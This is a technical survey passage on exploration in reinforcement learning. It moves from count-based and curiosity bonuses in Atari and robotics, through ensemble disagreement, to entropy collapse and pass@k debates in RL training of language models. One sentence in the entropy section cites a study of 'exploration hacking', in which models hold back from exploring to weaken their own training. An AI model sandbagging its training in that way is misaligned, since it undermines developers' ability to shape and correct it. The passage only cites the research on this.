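Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game set in rooms full of traps, became the standard test for these methods. To earn the first reward, the player must climb down ladders, jump between platforms, avoid an enemy and fetch a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that DQN, a well-known Atari agent with ε-greedy exploration, scored 0 after 200 million frames.

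Bellemare and colleagues gave their agent a pseudo-count bonus, and within 50 million frames it learned to pass through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. By 100 million frames, one run consistently scored 6,600 points. Burda and colleagues later trained agents on six hard games for about two billion frames each. Their baseline was PPO without a bonus.

| Game | No bonus | Random network distillation | Average human |
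|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

The bonus made a large difference in three of the games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best agent often found 22 rooms. In a longer run with different settings, an agent visited all 24 and completed the first level once. An agent that received only the bonus, without the game's score, found as many as 21 rooms.

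The agent rarely completed the level because the last room is behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so the player must leave two easier doors closed and give up the points for opening them. The bonus for saving the keys was too small to make up for those points. Once the agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it also tended to stay near danger, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or standing between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that the bonus for such moments stays high because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

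Later systems did much better. In 2019, Uber's Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points by storing the states it had reached and returning to them before exploring further. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games, using random network distillation as part of its bonus.

### A new state is not a new comparison

In these Atari experiments, the bonus depended on the screen and not on the action. Such a bonus helps an agent reach new places, but it doesn't ensure that the agent compares different actions in the same place.

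Suppose the commuter receives a bonus of 1/√n for arriving somewhere she has been n times. Both roads end at the office, which she has reached 200 times by the highway. The bonus for arriving is 0.07 by either road, so it gives her no reason to try the back road. If she counts state-action pairs instead, the highway still has a bonus of 0.07, but the back road has a count of zero and gets the largest bonus allowed. She takes the back road and can then compare the two for the first time.

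If the back road passes through villages she has never seen, a bonus for new places would reward her for driving it, but she can't know this until she has taken the road once. Atari agents usually rely on random steps for such discoveries. For example, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) used ε-greedy choice in every agent that received a bonus.

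Counting state-action pairs lets the agent compare actions in every state it keeps returning to, though sometimes only roughly. UCB1's bonus for a neglected arm grows with ln t, so the agent eventually tries it again, whereas R-max can drop an action for good after m tries. Both try bad actions too few times to measure precisely how bad they are. UCB1's limit on pulls of a worse arm is 8 ln T/Δ², where Δ is the gap between that arm's average reward and the best arm's, so doubling the gap cuts the limit to a quarter. Counting pairs also takes more data than counting states, since an Atari game with 18 actions has 18 times as many pairs as screens.

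### When do bonuses help?

Published results are hard to compare because researchers often change the learning algorithm and the length of training along with the bonus. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested several bonuses on the same agent, Rainbow, training it for 200 million frames on each game. In Montezuma's Revenge, ε-greedy exploration did poorly, while agents with bonuses reliably scored 2,500, and the one with the pseudo-count bonus reached 5,000. But in five of six hard games, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy.

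On easier games, the pseudo-count bonus lowered the score in every game but one, and random network distillation only matched ε-greedy. The novelty bonus in Dabney and colleagues' comparison had similarly mixed results. A bonus changes what the agent maximizes, so it can draw the agent away from points it would have found without the bonus.

These results don't rule out larger benefits from longer training. Burda and colleagues trained for about ten times as many frames and added techniques that Ali Taïga and colleagues left out. The experiments suggest that a bonus helps when random steps almost never find a reward, but hurts performance somewhat when they often do. Researchers have since applied counts to other problems, including reasoning by language models in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026).

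A bonus can also fail when the agent maximizes it perfectly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm may go off once, at an unpredictable time, or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently switches off the display. Or it can keep the display on and press buttons that produce random symbols. The agent already knows the probabilities of these symbols, so it learns nothing from the display.

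Suppose the bonus for each observation is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times that observation has appeared before. After inspecting, the agent sees almost only zeros, and its bonuses total about 200 over 10,000 steps. If it keeps the display on and always presses the button for the two rarer symbols, its bonuses total about 340. Viteri and colleagues prove that over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximizes this bonus skips the inspection.

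Their result concerns the best policies for a given bonus, not what an agent experiences while learning them. It also concerns counts of observations, and observations can be varied without being informative. They prove that rewarding the agent for the total information it gains about which world is real avoids this failure, provided the agent starts with a finite list of possible worlds and gives each some probability.

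## How does disagreement between models show what to try next?

A visit count records how often an agent has tried something, but not how much the agent can still learn from it. A robot that has pushed many wooden blocks can predict fairly well what will happen when it pushes a new one, even though its count for that block is zero. An agent that has tossed a coin ten thousand times can estimate the coin's odds accurately, but it still can't predict the next toss any better than the first.

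*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the agent collects more. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the world, so more data doesn't remove it. An exploring agent should look for epistemic uncertainty and ignore aleatoric uncertainty, but both lead to wrong predictions.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its own prediction errors. The agent trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and its reward for each step is

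reward = |predicted next state − actual next state|.

Errors tend to be large where the model has had little training data. The agent therefore goes there, the new data improve the model, and the reward shrinks.

A reward for prediction error doesn't fade when the agent watches noise. Suppose one pixel of a television showing static is +1 or −1 in each frame, with equal probability. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0, which is off by 1 every time. The rest of the house becomes less rewarding as the agent learns about it, but the television still gives a reward of 1 per frame, so the agent ends up watching static. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, point out that the agent may also create the noise itself, for example by pressing a button on the remote control.

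Schmidhuber's second proposal, also from 1991, rewards the drop in error after the model trains on the new observation. Static offers little to learn, so its reward should be small. But Bhaskara and Wang (2026) explain in *Curiosity-Critic* that a single observation gives only a rough measure of progress. They train a second network to estimate the error that will remain once the model has learned all it can, and the reward is the current error minus this estimate. For the pixel, both numbers are 1, so the reward is 0. In a grid world that mixed learnable and random events, their agent learned a more accurate model than agents that used prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation.

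### Asking several models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, compare the predictions of several models with each other instead of comparing one model's prediction with the outcome. They adapted the idea from a 1992 method for choosing which examples a person should label for a learning program. The agent works as follows:

1. Collect some experience, recording each state, action and next state.
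2. Train several models, typically five, to predict the next state from the state and action. Each starts from different random weights and trains on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement.
3. For any state and action, compute the variance of the models' predictions.
4. Train a policy to maximise the total variance over the coming steps.
5. Follow that policy, add the new data, and return to step 2.

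Suppose a robot arm can push an object or wait. Five models predict that a push will move the object by 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, and the variance is

(0.16 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.16)/5 = 0.08.

All five models predict a movement of about 0 for waiting, so the variance for waiting is about 0 and the arm pushes instead. If the object moves by 0.6 each time, the five predictions soon gather around 0.6, the variance falls, and the arm tries something else. It now has data on pushing as well as waiting, so it can estimate the effect of a push.

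This reward depends on the action as well as the state, and the agent can calculate it before acting. A bonus for new places gave the commuter no reason to try the back road, but this reward would give one if the models' predictions about that road differed.

The television stops attracting the agent for a different reason. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of the pixel values in its own sample. After n frames, the five models' averages differ by about 1/√n, so their variance is about 1/n. This variance falls below the push's 0.08 after about a dozen frames and reaches 0.01 after 100, although every model's prediction is still off from the actual pixel value by about 1.

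The stronger the noise, the longer the models disagree about it. If a noisy pixel's values have a standard deviation of 10, the variance between the models' predictions is about 100/n after n frames, so it takes 10,000 frames to fall to 0.01. An agent that seeks out disagreement can therefore waste a lot of time on noise before the models agree.

### The first experiments

Pathak and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error kept giving a higher reward for the 1s, but disagreement fell to almost zero for both. In a 3D maze with a reward at the goal, the two methods did about equally well. When the experimenters added a television whose channel the agent could change, the agent that used disagreement did better.

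They also tried the method on a real robot arm with three objects on a table. The arm had about 1.6 million possible actions, each combining a position, an angle and a choice between pushing and grasping. Because the variance doesn't depend on the outcome, the program could calculate how a small change in the policy would change the variance, and adjust the policy directly. After 700 interactions, the arm touched previously unseen objects in 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy that sought prediction errors. The last policy learned by ordinary trial and error, so the gap between 67% and 1% reflects the training method as well as the reward.

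Many earlier agents measured a state's novelty only after reaching it, when it was no longer new. Plan2Explore, described in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020), learns a world model from camera images and trains its exploring policy on imagined sequences. It can therefore head for states several steps ahead where five small prediction models are likely to disagree.

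Sekar and colleagues relate this to the *expected information gain*, which measures how much an observation would tell the agent about the right model:

information gain = H(next state | s, a) − H(next state | w, s, a).

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits, and w stands for the parameters of the correct model. The first term is the total uncertainty and the second is the part that would remain if the agent knew w. A toss of a coin known to be fair has a gain of 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If a switch is equally likely to be connected to a lamp or not, pressing it has a gain of 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Plan2Explore's models all assume the same amount of noise everywhere, which makes the second term constant. The agent then gains most where the predictions are furthest apart, and the variance serves as an approximation. (Sekar and colleagues divide by the number of models minus one, which would give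 0.10 for the push.)

In the tests, the agent controlled simulated robots that it saw only through a camera. It explored without any task reward, and then learned each task inside its world model. The table gives average scores, and the second column is for agents that explored for a million steps and then had 150,000 steps with the task reward.

| Method | 20 tasks, no practice with the reward | 8 tasks, brief practice |
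|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
| Prediction error | 489 | 538 |
| Disagreement without planning ahead | not tested on all | 259 |
| Random actions | 342 | 155 |
| Dreamer, with the task reward throughout | 695 | 700 |

Planning ahead accounts for much of the benefit. Random exploration still beat Plan2Explore on four of the 20 tasks, three of which involved turning or spinning an object with a finger.

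Plan2Explore's world model was also useful for more than one task. Dreamer, an earlier version of DreamerV3, learned to make a simulated cheetah run forward, but the data it collected were little better than random data for teaching the cheetah to run backward or to flip forward or backward. Plan2Explore's data supported all four skills.

### Combining disagreement with a task

An agent with a job to do has to weigh information against reward. Suppose each push costs the robot 0.6 in energy and it earns the distance the object moves. The average prediction is 0.5, so a push appears to lose 0.1 and a greedy robot waits forever. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, add a bonus for uncertainty:

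score = predicted reward + λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets the weight of exploration. The five predictions have a standard deviation of 0.28, so the robot pushes if λ is above about 0.35.

Sukhija and colleagues prove that with a suitable λ, every policy's score is, with high probability, at least as high as its true value, which makes the agent optimistic in the same sense as UCB1. Over N episodes, the agent's regret grows at most in proportion to Γ<sup>3/2</sup>√N, where Γ measures how hard the environment is to learn and grows only logarithmically with N in the simplest case. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a continuous environment of limited complexity, and a statistical model with reliable uncertainty estimates. For larger problems they use neural networks and tune λ by experiment or automatically.

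In one test of the method, a radio-controlled car had to park by drifting, with rewards only near the goal. With the bonus, the car learned the manoeuvre in 20 trials. Without it, the same learning program succeeded in one of five runs, and in the others the car learned to stay where it was. On most tasks learned from images, the bonus made no difference, but it helped on a few, including the Atari game Venture, where Dreamer earned no reward without it.

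*MaxInfoRL* (2024) adds a similar bonus to agents that don't otherwise use a model of the environment. These agents must train an ensemble just to calculate the bonus, which takes more computation.

### Is disagreement the best signal?

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, tested 24 exploration rewards in the same DreamerV3 agent. Across 25 tasks that involved controlling simulated bodies, disagreement was among the best, and many of the methods matched an agent trained with the task reward. In Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, plain prediction error did very well, but even the best method reached only 51% of the reference score.

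Keller and colleagues got their best transfer on image-based tasks of this kind with Never Give Up, a method that combines novelty within an episode with novelty across all of the agent's training. This suggests choosing the reward to suit the environment, but a designer may not know the environment in advance.

Noise also changes how the agents rank. Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds of a car in a simple driving task into 100 cells, then measured how much of this space several agents explored. In a second version of the task, one extra action froze the car and returned random numbers. The figures are averages over five runs.

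| Reward for | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error on learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The noise hurt the ensemble far less than it hurt the agent that sought prediction errors. Hou and colleagues' own method, the learning-progress reward, subtracts the current model's error from the error expected of its previous version. Noise hurt this method the least, but its results varied by about 15 percentage points between runs, so its six-point lead over the ensemble is weak evidence that it is better.

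### Acting on one plausible model at a time

An agent can also explore without a bonus by using Thompson sampling, which did well in the earlier bandit experiments and also works in longer tasks. As Sukhija and colleagues describe it, the agent draws one model at random, weighted by plausibility, and follows the policy that would be best if that model were true. After the episode, it updates its beliefs and draws again.

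Two of the five models of the push predict 0.7 and 0.9, enough to outweigh the penalty of 0.6 for pushing. If all five models are equally plausible, the robot therefore pushes in about two episodes out of five. If the object moves by 0.8, the models shift towards 0.8 and the robot soon pushes every time. If it moves by 0.3, the robot learns this and stops pushing.

A Thompson agent learns only about actions that might be best. If the five predictions ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, it would never push, whereas an agent rewarded only for disagreement would push to find out which model was right. The Thompson agent is better for a single fixed task, but it learns less that would help if the task changed.

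Sampling from all plausible models of a complex environment is often too hard to compute. Sekar and colleagues credit Ian Osband and colleagues with an efficient 2016 approximation that uses an ensemble of value functions. Each member learns its own estimate of Q(s,a) from a different sample of the data, and the agent follows one randomly chosen member for a whole episode.

Following one member for a whole episode matters when a reward lies many steps away. Suppose only one of five members predicts a reward at the end of the 20-choice task, and the other four would each make the wrong choice at every step. An agent that picks a member at random once per episode makes all 20 correct choices in about one episode out of five. If it picked again at every step, it would succeed in about one episode out of 10¹⁴. But if no member predicts the distant reward, this method doesn't direct the agent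 toward it.

### Trying actions where they can have an effect

A robot arm learns little about an object it can't reach, so Seitzer and colleagues measure how much the agent's action can influence an object in the current state. Their measure is the mutual information between the action and the object's next position, given the state. It is zero if the object would end up in the same place whatever the arm did. It would be one bit if the arm chose at random between two actions, one that always moved the object left and one that always moved it right.

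To estimate how much difference an action makes, the program uses a network trained to predict a range of likely next positions for each action. It considers 64 random actions and compares each prediction with the average of all 64. When exploring, it takes the action whose prediction differs most from that average, or a random action if none appears to make a difference.

One test of this used a simulated arm that had to pick up an object and move it to a target. The arm explored in 30% of its steps, and it needed roughly half as much data when it chose all these exploratory actions by their predicted influence instead of at random. In a separate test, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times faster when it got a bonus reward for reaching states where it could influence the object. With that reward alone and no task, the arm learned to grasp, lift and hold the object within 2,000 episodes.

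Rewarding an agent for influence sends it to different places than rewarding it for disagreement. Once all five models predict that a push moves the object by 0.6, their disagreement is zero, but the arm can still influence the object as much as before. A reward for influence therefore keeps the arm near objects after it has learned how they move, which helps if the task involves moving them. In Seitzer and colleagues' comparison, every version of their influence-based method learned faster than an agent using ensemble disagreement, though disagreement also worked.

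The designers had to tell the program which object mattered and give it the object's coordinates. The method also assumes that the agent sees the full state, and the networks sometimes failed to learn that the arm's actions affected the object.

### When the models agree and are wrong

Models that share data and design can make the same mistake. In the fertiliser example, models with different starting guesses disagree about the untried dose, x = 2, so the agent has a reason to try it. But if every model starts at α = β = 0, they all predict about 7.5 after training, while the true value is 8. Training each model on a different sample of the data doesn't help, because every sample contains only x = 1.

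Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a similar failure in a world model that predicts how a T-shaped block moves when a simulated robot pushes it. They trained three prediction models on top of the same fixed image-processing network. Partway through 200 test runs, they made the floor slippery, so that the block slid on after a push. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its own. Disagreement rose most, to 1.13 times its normal level, when they changed only the lighting.

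This happened because the training data contained a single level of friction and the block moved only while the robot was pushing it, so the models could predict well from the current image and the action without using the block's speed. To check this, Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier images in the models' input with copies of the current one, which removed all signs of motion. On the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3%. The models did not use motion, the only clue that the floor had changed, so they had no basis for disagreement. Khan and Šiljak expect that more varied starting weights would not solve this, and suggest models that infer from recent motion how objects respond.

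The experiment covers one task and three models, which were trained for about 5% as many steps as the original system. But the original system also made almost no use of the block's motion. The result matters for robots that use disagreement to avoid danger as well as for those that use it to explore.

Disagreement can also mislead an agent when its models predict many steps ahead. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) examined Dreamer-type models predicting 50 steps from unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement began high but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the errors in predicted body positions kept growing. The predicted sequences appeared to drift back towards familiar situations, and the models also predicted too much reward. An agent that plans toward disagreement could therefore overlook something unfamiliar because its model predicts a return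 to familiar states.

In Khan and Šiljak's system, disagreement kept rising over 50 steps instead of falling in this way. But it became a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. Its rank correlation with the actual error, where 1 would be a perfect match, dropped from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 at 15 steps.

An agent can detect some of the mistakes its models share by acting and comparing the result with its prediction. On the slippery floor, the difference between the predicted and observed image features rose to 2.08 times its normal level after one step. A television showing static also produces large differences, so the agent still has to find out whether more data would reduce them.

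## What happens when a language model in training stops varying its answers?

Unlike an ensemble, which gets its disagreement from several models, a language model in training usually has to produce variety itself by answering the same question several times in different ways. If its answers all become equally good or equally bad, the data no longer show which choices are better, and the model stops learning.

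*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes such a model in the terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. An action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible token. In the simplest case, the only reward comes when the answer is complete.

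### Grading answers against each other

Training with *verifiable rewards* uses questions whose answers a program can check, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. In a common method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the trainer does the following for each question:

1. Sample a group of answers from the model, often eight.
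2. Check each answer and record its reward.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is the answer's *advantage*.
4. Raise the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage, and lower it for those with a negative one.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, write the advantage of answer i in a group of G answers as

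A<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> − (r<sub>1</sub> + … + r<sub>G</sub>)/G.

If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that round.

This happens often with hard questions. If a correct answer has probability 0.01, eight samples contain none with probability 0.99⁸, or 92%, and even 64 samples contain none 53% of the time. Very easy questions cause the same problem because all the samples are often correct. At a probability of 0.5, fewer than 1% of groups of eight have equal rewards. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) reports an extreme case from agents trained to work in a computer terminal, where GRPO's gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, was exactly zero in 43 of the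 last 45 updates.

### How reinforcing winners narrows the next sample

*Policy entropy* measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token. At one position it is

H = −Σ<sub>v</sub> π(v|s) log π(v|s),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. Researchers usually average it over all positions in many answers, as in *No Free Lunch* (2025). With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69. If one has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is 0.06.

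Training tends to lower this number even when several different answers are right. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, both correctly, and makes a mistake the other 30%. The average reward is 0.7, so a right answer has an advantage of 0.3 and a wrong one −0.7. A turns up six times as often as B, so it gets six times as much reinforcement. In a simple softmax model, where each option's score changes by its probability times its advantage, one update raises A to 67%, cuts the mistake to 23%, and slightly lowers B, to 9.7%, even though B is correct.

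The model draws its next answers from these new probabilities, so B appears less often and gets even less reinforcement. According to *ENVS* (2026), this compounding is why the narrowing continues from one update to the next. The effect is a weaker form of what happens when a greedy agent locks onto one arm.

According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), entropy falls when likely answers tend to earn the reward and rises when unlikely ones do. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive this from the covariance between a token's probability and the change in its score, a change proportional to the token's advantage. In their experiments the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling.

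Cui and colleagues also found that a simple curve relates entropy H to test performance R:

R = −a × e<sup>H</sup> + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. On this curve, lowering H from 0.5 to 0.1 gains about five times as much as lowering it from 0.1 to 0. The fit covers runs in which nobody intervened to keep entropy up. In those runs, entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of training, while performance made 76% of its eventual gain, according to a 2025 summary of *The Entropy Mechanism*.

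Low entropy can also slow learning directly. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) explains that policy entropy limits the size of the gradient, so a model that is nearly certain of every token can hardly change.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports one such decline in a small model that answered questions by searching for information. Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, equivalent to going from about 1.2 equally likely tokens at each position to 1.07. The answers in each group became more alike, as did their rewards, and learning stalled. The run didn't crash, so it still looked healthy. *Exploration Hacking* studies models that hold back from exploring and so weaken their own training.

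### Keeping the answers varied

Verma first tried rewarding entropy directly. A small bonus didn't stop the decline, and a large one made the model spread its probability so widely that its answers became incoherent. No fixed bonus size worked throughout training, because the pressure towards low entropy changed.

Another remedy changes a safety limit in the update. GRPO compares each token's new probability with its old one and usually stops rewarding a change once the ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. A token with probability 0.8 can therefore rise to 0.96 in one round, while a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. *Clip-higher* raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one alone, a rule that *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) writes as

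clip(ratio, 1 − ε<sub>low</sub>, 1 + ε<sub>high</sub>).

With an upper limit of 1.28, the probability of a rare token that is repeatedly rewarded can grow from 0.01 to about 0.12 in ten rounds, compared with 0.06 under the usual limit. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the upper and lower limits separately on maths problems. Entropy rose when the upper limit was removed and fell when the lower limit was removed.

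Cui and colleagues instead act on the small share of tokens with the highest covariance, which cause most of the decline. Their *Clip-Cov* leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and *KL-Cov* penalises changes in their probabilities. The table gives average scores on maths tests from their own experiments, as listed in *Recipe* (2025), a user guide to the training library verl.

| Method | Model with 7 billion parameters | Model with 32 billion parameters |
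|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Verma's results fit this order. Clip-higher alone only delayed the fall in entropy. Adding Clip-Cov kept entropy within a band, though it was still drifting down slowly and had reached about 0.64 after 750 steps. That version remained the best of the five when Verma retested them on 500 questions per dataset. But in one Clip-Cov run in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as the answers grew until they hit the length limit. Nearly every answer was then wrong, so most groups had no difference in reward to learn from, and most updates contained no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on.

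*Dynamic sampling* addresses that shortage of contrast by discarding groups whose answers all receive the same reward and drawing more until the batch is full. At a success probability of 0.01, it takes about 13 groups of eight on average to find one with a correct answer, so the trainer generates many answers it never uses. Verma notes that DAPO, the system that introduced dynamic sampling, reportedly beat an earlier model on a maths competition with half the training steps. DAPO also used clip-higher, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of dropping groups.

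*GRPODropout* (2026) instead drops individual answers that may reduce entropy if reinforced. It removed 12.1% of the data and raised average accuracy by 1.55 percentage points over GRPO across three model sizes. At the end of training, entropy was about five and a half times as high as with GRPO on the training questions, and three and a half times as high on questions from another test.

Li and colleagues add a bonus for rare answers. Their training objective favours lowering the probability of answers that the previous version of the model tends to give, which leaves more probability for other answers. As with upper confidence bounds, the reasoning is that answers the model has hardly tried may be good. Accuracy rose by 1.0% to 1.3% over the strongest alternatives on three sets of reasoning problems, and by 1.5% on average on five kinds of task outside the training data.

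A bonus of this kind can reward an answer merely for being unusual. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, avoid this by scoring whole sets of answers:

score of a set = average reward × diversity of its strategies.

Another language model groups the answers by strategy. If diversity is the number of strategies divided by the number of answers, four correct answers that all use one strategy score 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. Four answers that use three strategies, with one answer wrong, score 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. A wrong answer can become more likely if it makes its sets more diverse, but a set with no correct answers scores zero however varied it is. Orney and colleagues report gains of up to 20% on maths tests in *pass@k*, the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is right.

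The last remedy is used only after training has started to go wrong. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, trained a research agent that could use search and other tools up to 75 times per task. Each task is expensive to run, and what the agent looks up early on determines much of what follows. If entropy keeps falling after reward has stopped rising, they go back to a copy of the model saved before the fall and continue training with a stronger entropy bonus and smaller updates. The agent did better after one such restart, but its limit on tool use had also been raised, so it is unclear how much the restart contributed.

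These gains come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. Only Cui and colleagues' table compares several remedies under the same conditions, and the methods that target particular tokens did best in it.

### Why falling entropy is not always a fault

A commuter who has learned that the back road is better should take it more often, and a model that has learned to add should put nearly all its probability on one next digit. Tai and colleagues therefore treat falling entropy as a failure only when reward has also stalled.

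In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, one method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet models of two sizes trained this way still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in a standard maths test. Methods that preserved more entropy did not consistently score higher. *Exploration vs Exploitation* cites researchers who trained models to minimise entropy and saw performance improve. Cui and colleagues' curve therefore describes the runs they fitted, and may not hold for methods that change entropy in other ways.

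High entropy does not guarantee learning either. In the terminal-agent run whose gradient fell to zero, GRPO's entropy had risen substantially late in training. A model can fail in many different ways, and when every answer in a group fails, the answers may vary but there is no difference in reward to learn from.

### Does training find new solutions or only sharpen old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether a model that loses variety in its answers also loses the ability to solve some problems, and whether this kind of training adds any abilities in return. The lost variety would matter little if it only removed other ways of reaching answers the model already gets right.

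Both sides rely on pass@k. For a question that a model answers correctly with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

Suppose the *base model*, the model before this training, gets each of two questions right 5% of the time. Training raises its success rate on the first question to 90% and lowers its rate on the second to zero. Averaged over the two questions, pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

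Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in maths, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained counterpart by about 9% at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to 25 hard school maths problems it had solved, they found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of them. The base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, so Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model reach such solutions more often without adding new ones. Learning from a stronger model's answers did add new ones.

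Later evidence supports part of this. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) tracks individual problems instead of average scores. After GRPO, a model could no longer solve 6.3% of problems that the base model had solved, but it solved 5.4% that the base model had not. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the model's output probabilities but left its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

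Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a falling average can hide new abilities. If a model answers a question correctly one time in eight, its pass@256 on that question is already almost exactly 1. Further training on the question can't raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the model's answers and make it worse on others. In their run with a 7-billion-parameter model, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised pass@1 on two hard tests from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

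Chen and colleagues tracked the questions that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they updated the model only on questions for which all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both hard tests. GRPO would learn nothing from such groups because it subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves zero when every answer is wrong. Their method doesn't subtract the average, so training made each wrong answer less likely and shifted probability to the alternatives.

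The same method also keeps reinforcing answers to questions the model always gets right. Leaving out those all-correct groups raised pass@256 on one test from 73.7% to 77.6%, close to the base model's 78.5%, but lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 36.5%. Stopping after five passes had similar effects on both scores. Part of the loss that Yue and colleagues measured may therefore come from training too long on questions the model already gets right. The evidence for new abilities is weaker, because failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of success on each try will fail all 256 tries 77% of the time.

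In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual token choices behind the improvement. On 120 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, training had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. But rules that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate the trained model's pauses, made the answers much worse.

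The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did. At k = 256 it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. So the trained model had learned useful choices that didn't show up in its own pass@256. Zhang and colleagues don't take this as proof of new reasoning, because the mixture is a third policy and its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

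What a model has learned beforehand also seems to matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly trained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, though many of Yue and colleagues' base models took the lead only at values of k above 32. After the model had studied written solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly sharpened its answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on artificial tasks that suggests a way to reconcile these findings. Reinforcement learning extended what models could do if earlier training had taught them the basic skills separately, because it could then teach them to combine those skills, but it generalised poorly if they had studied complete solutions instead.

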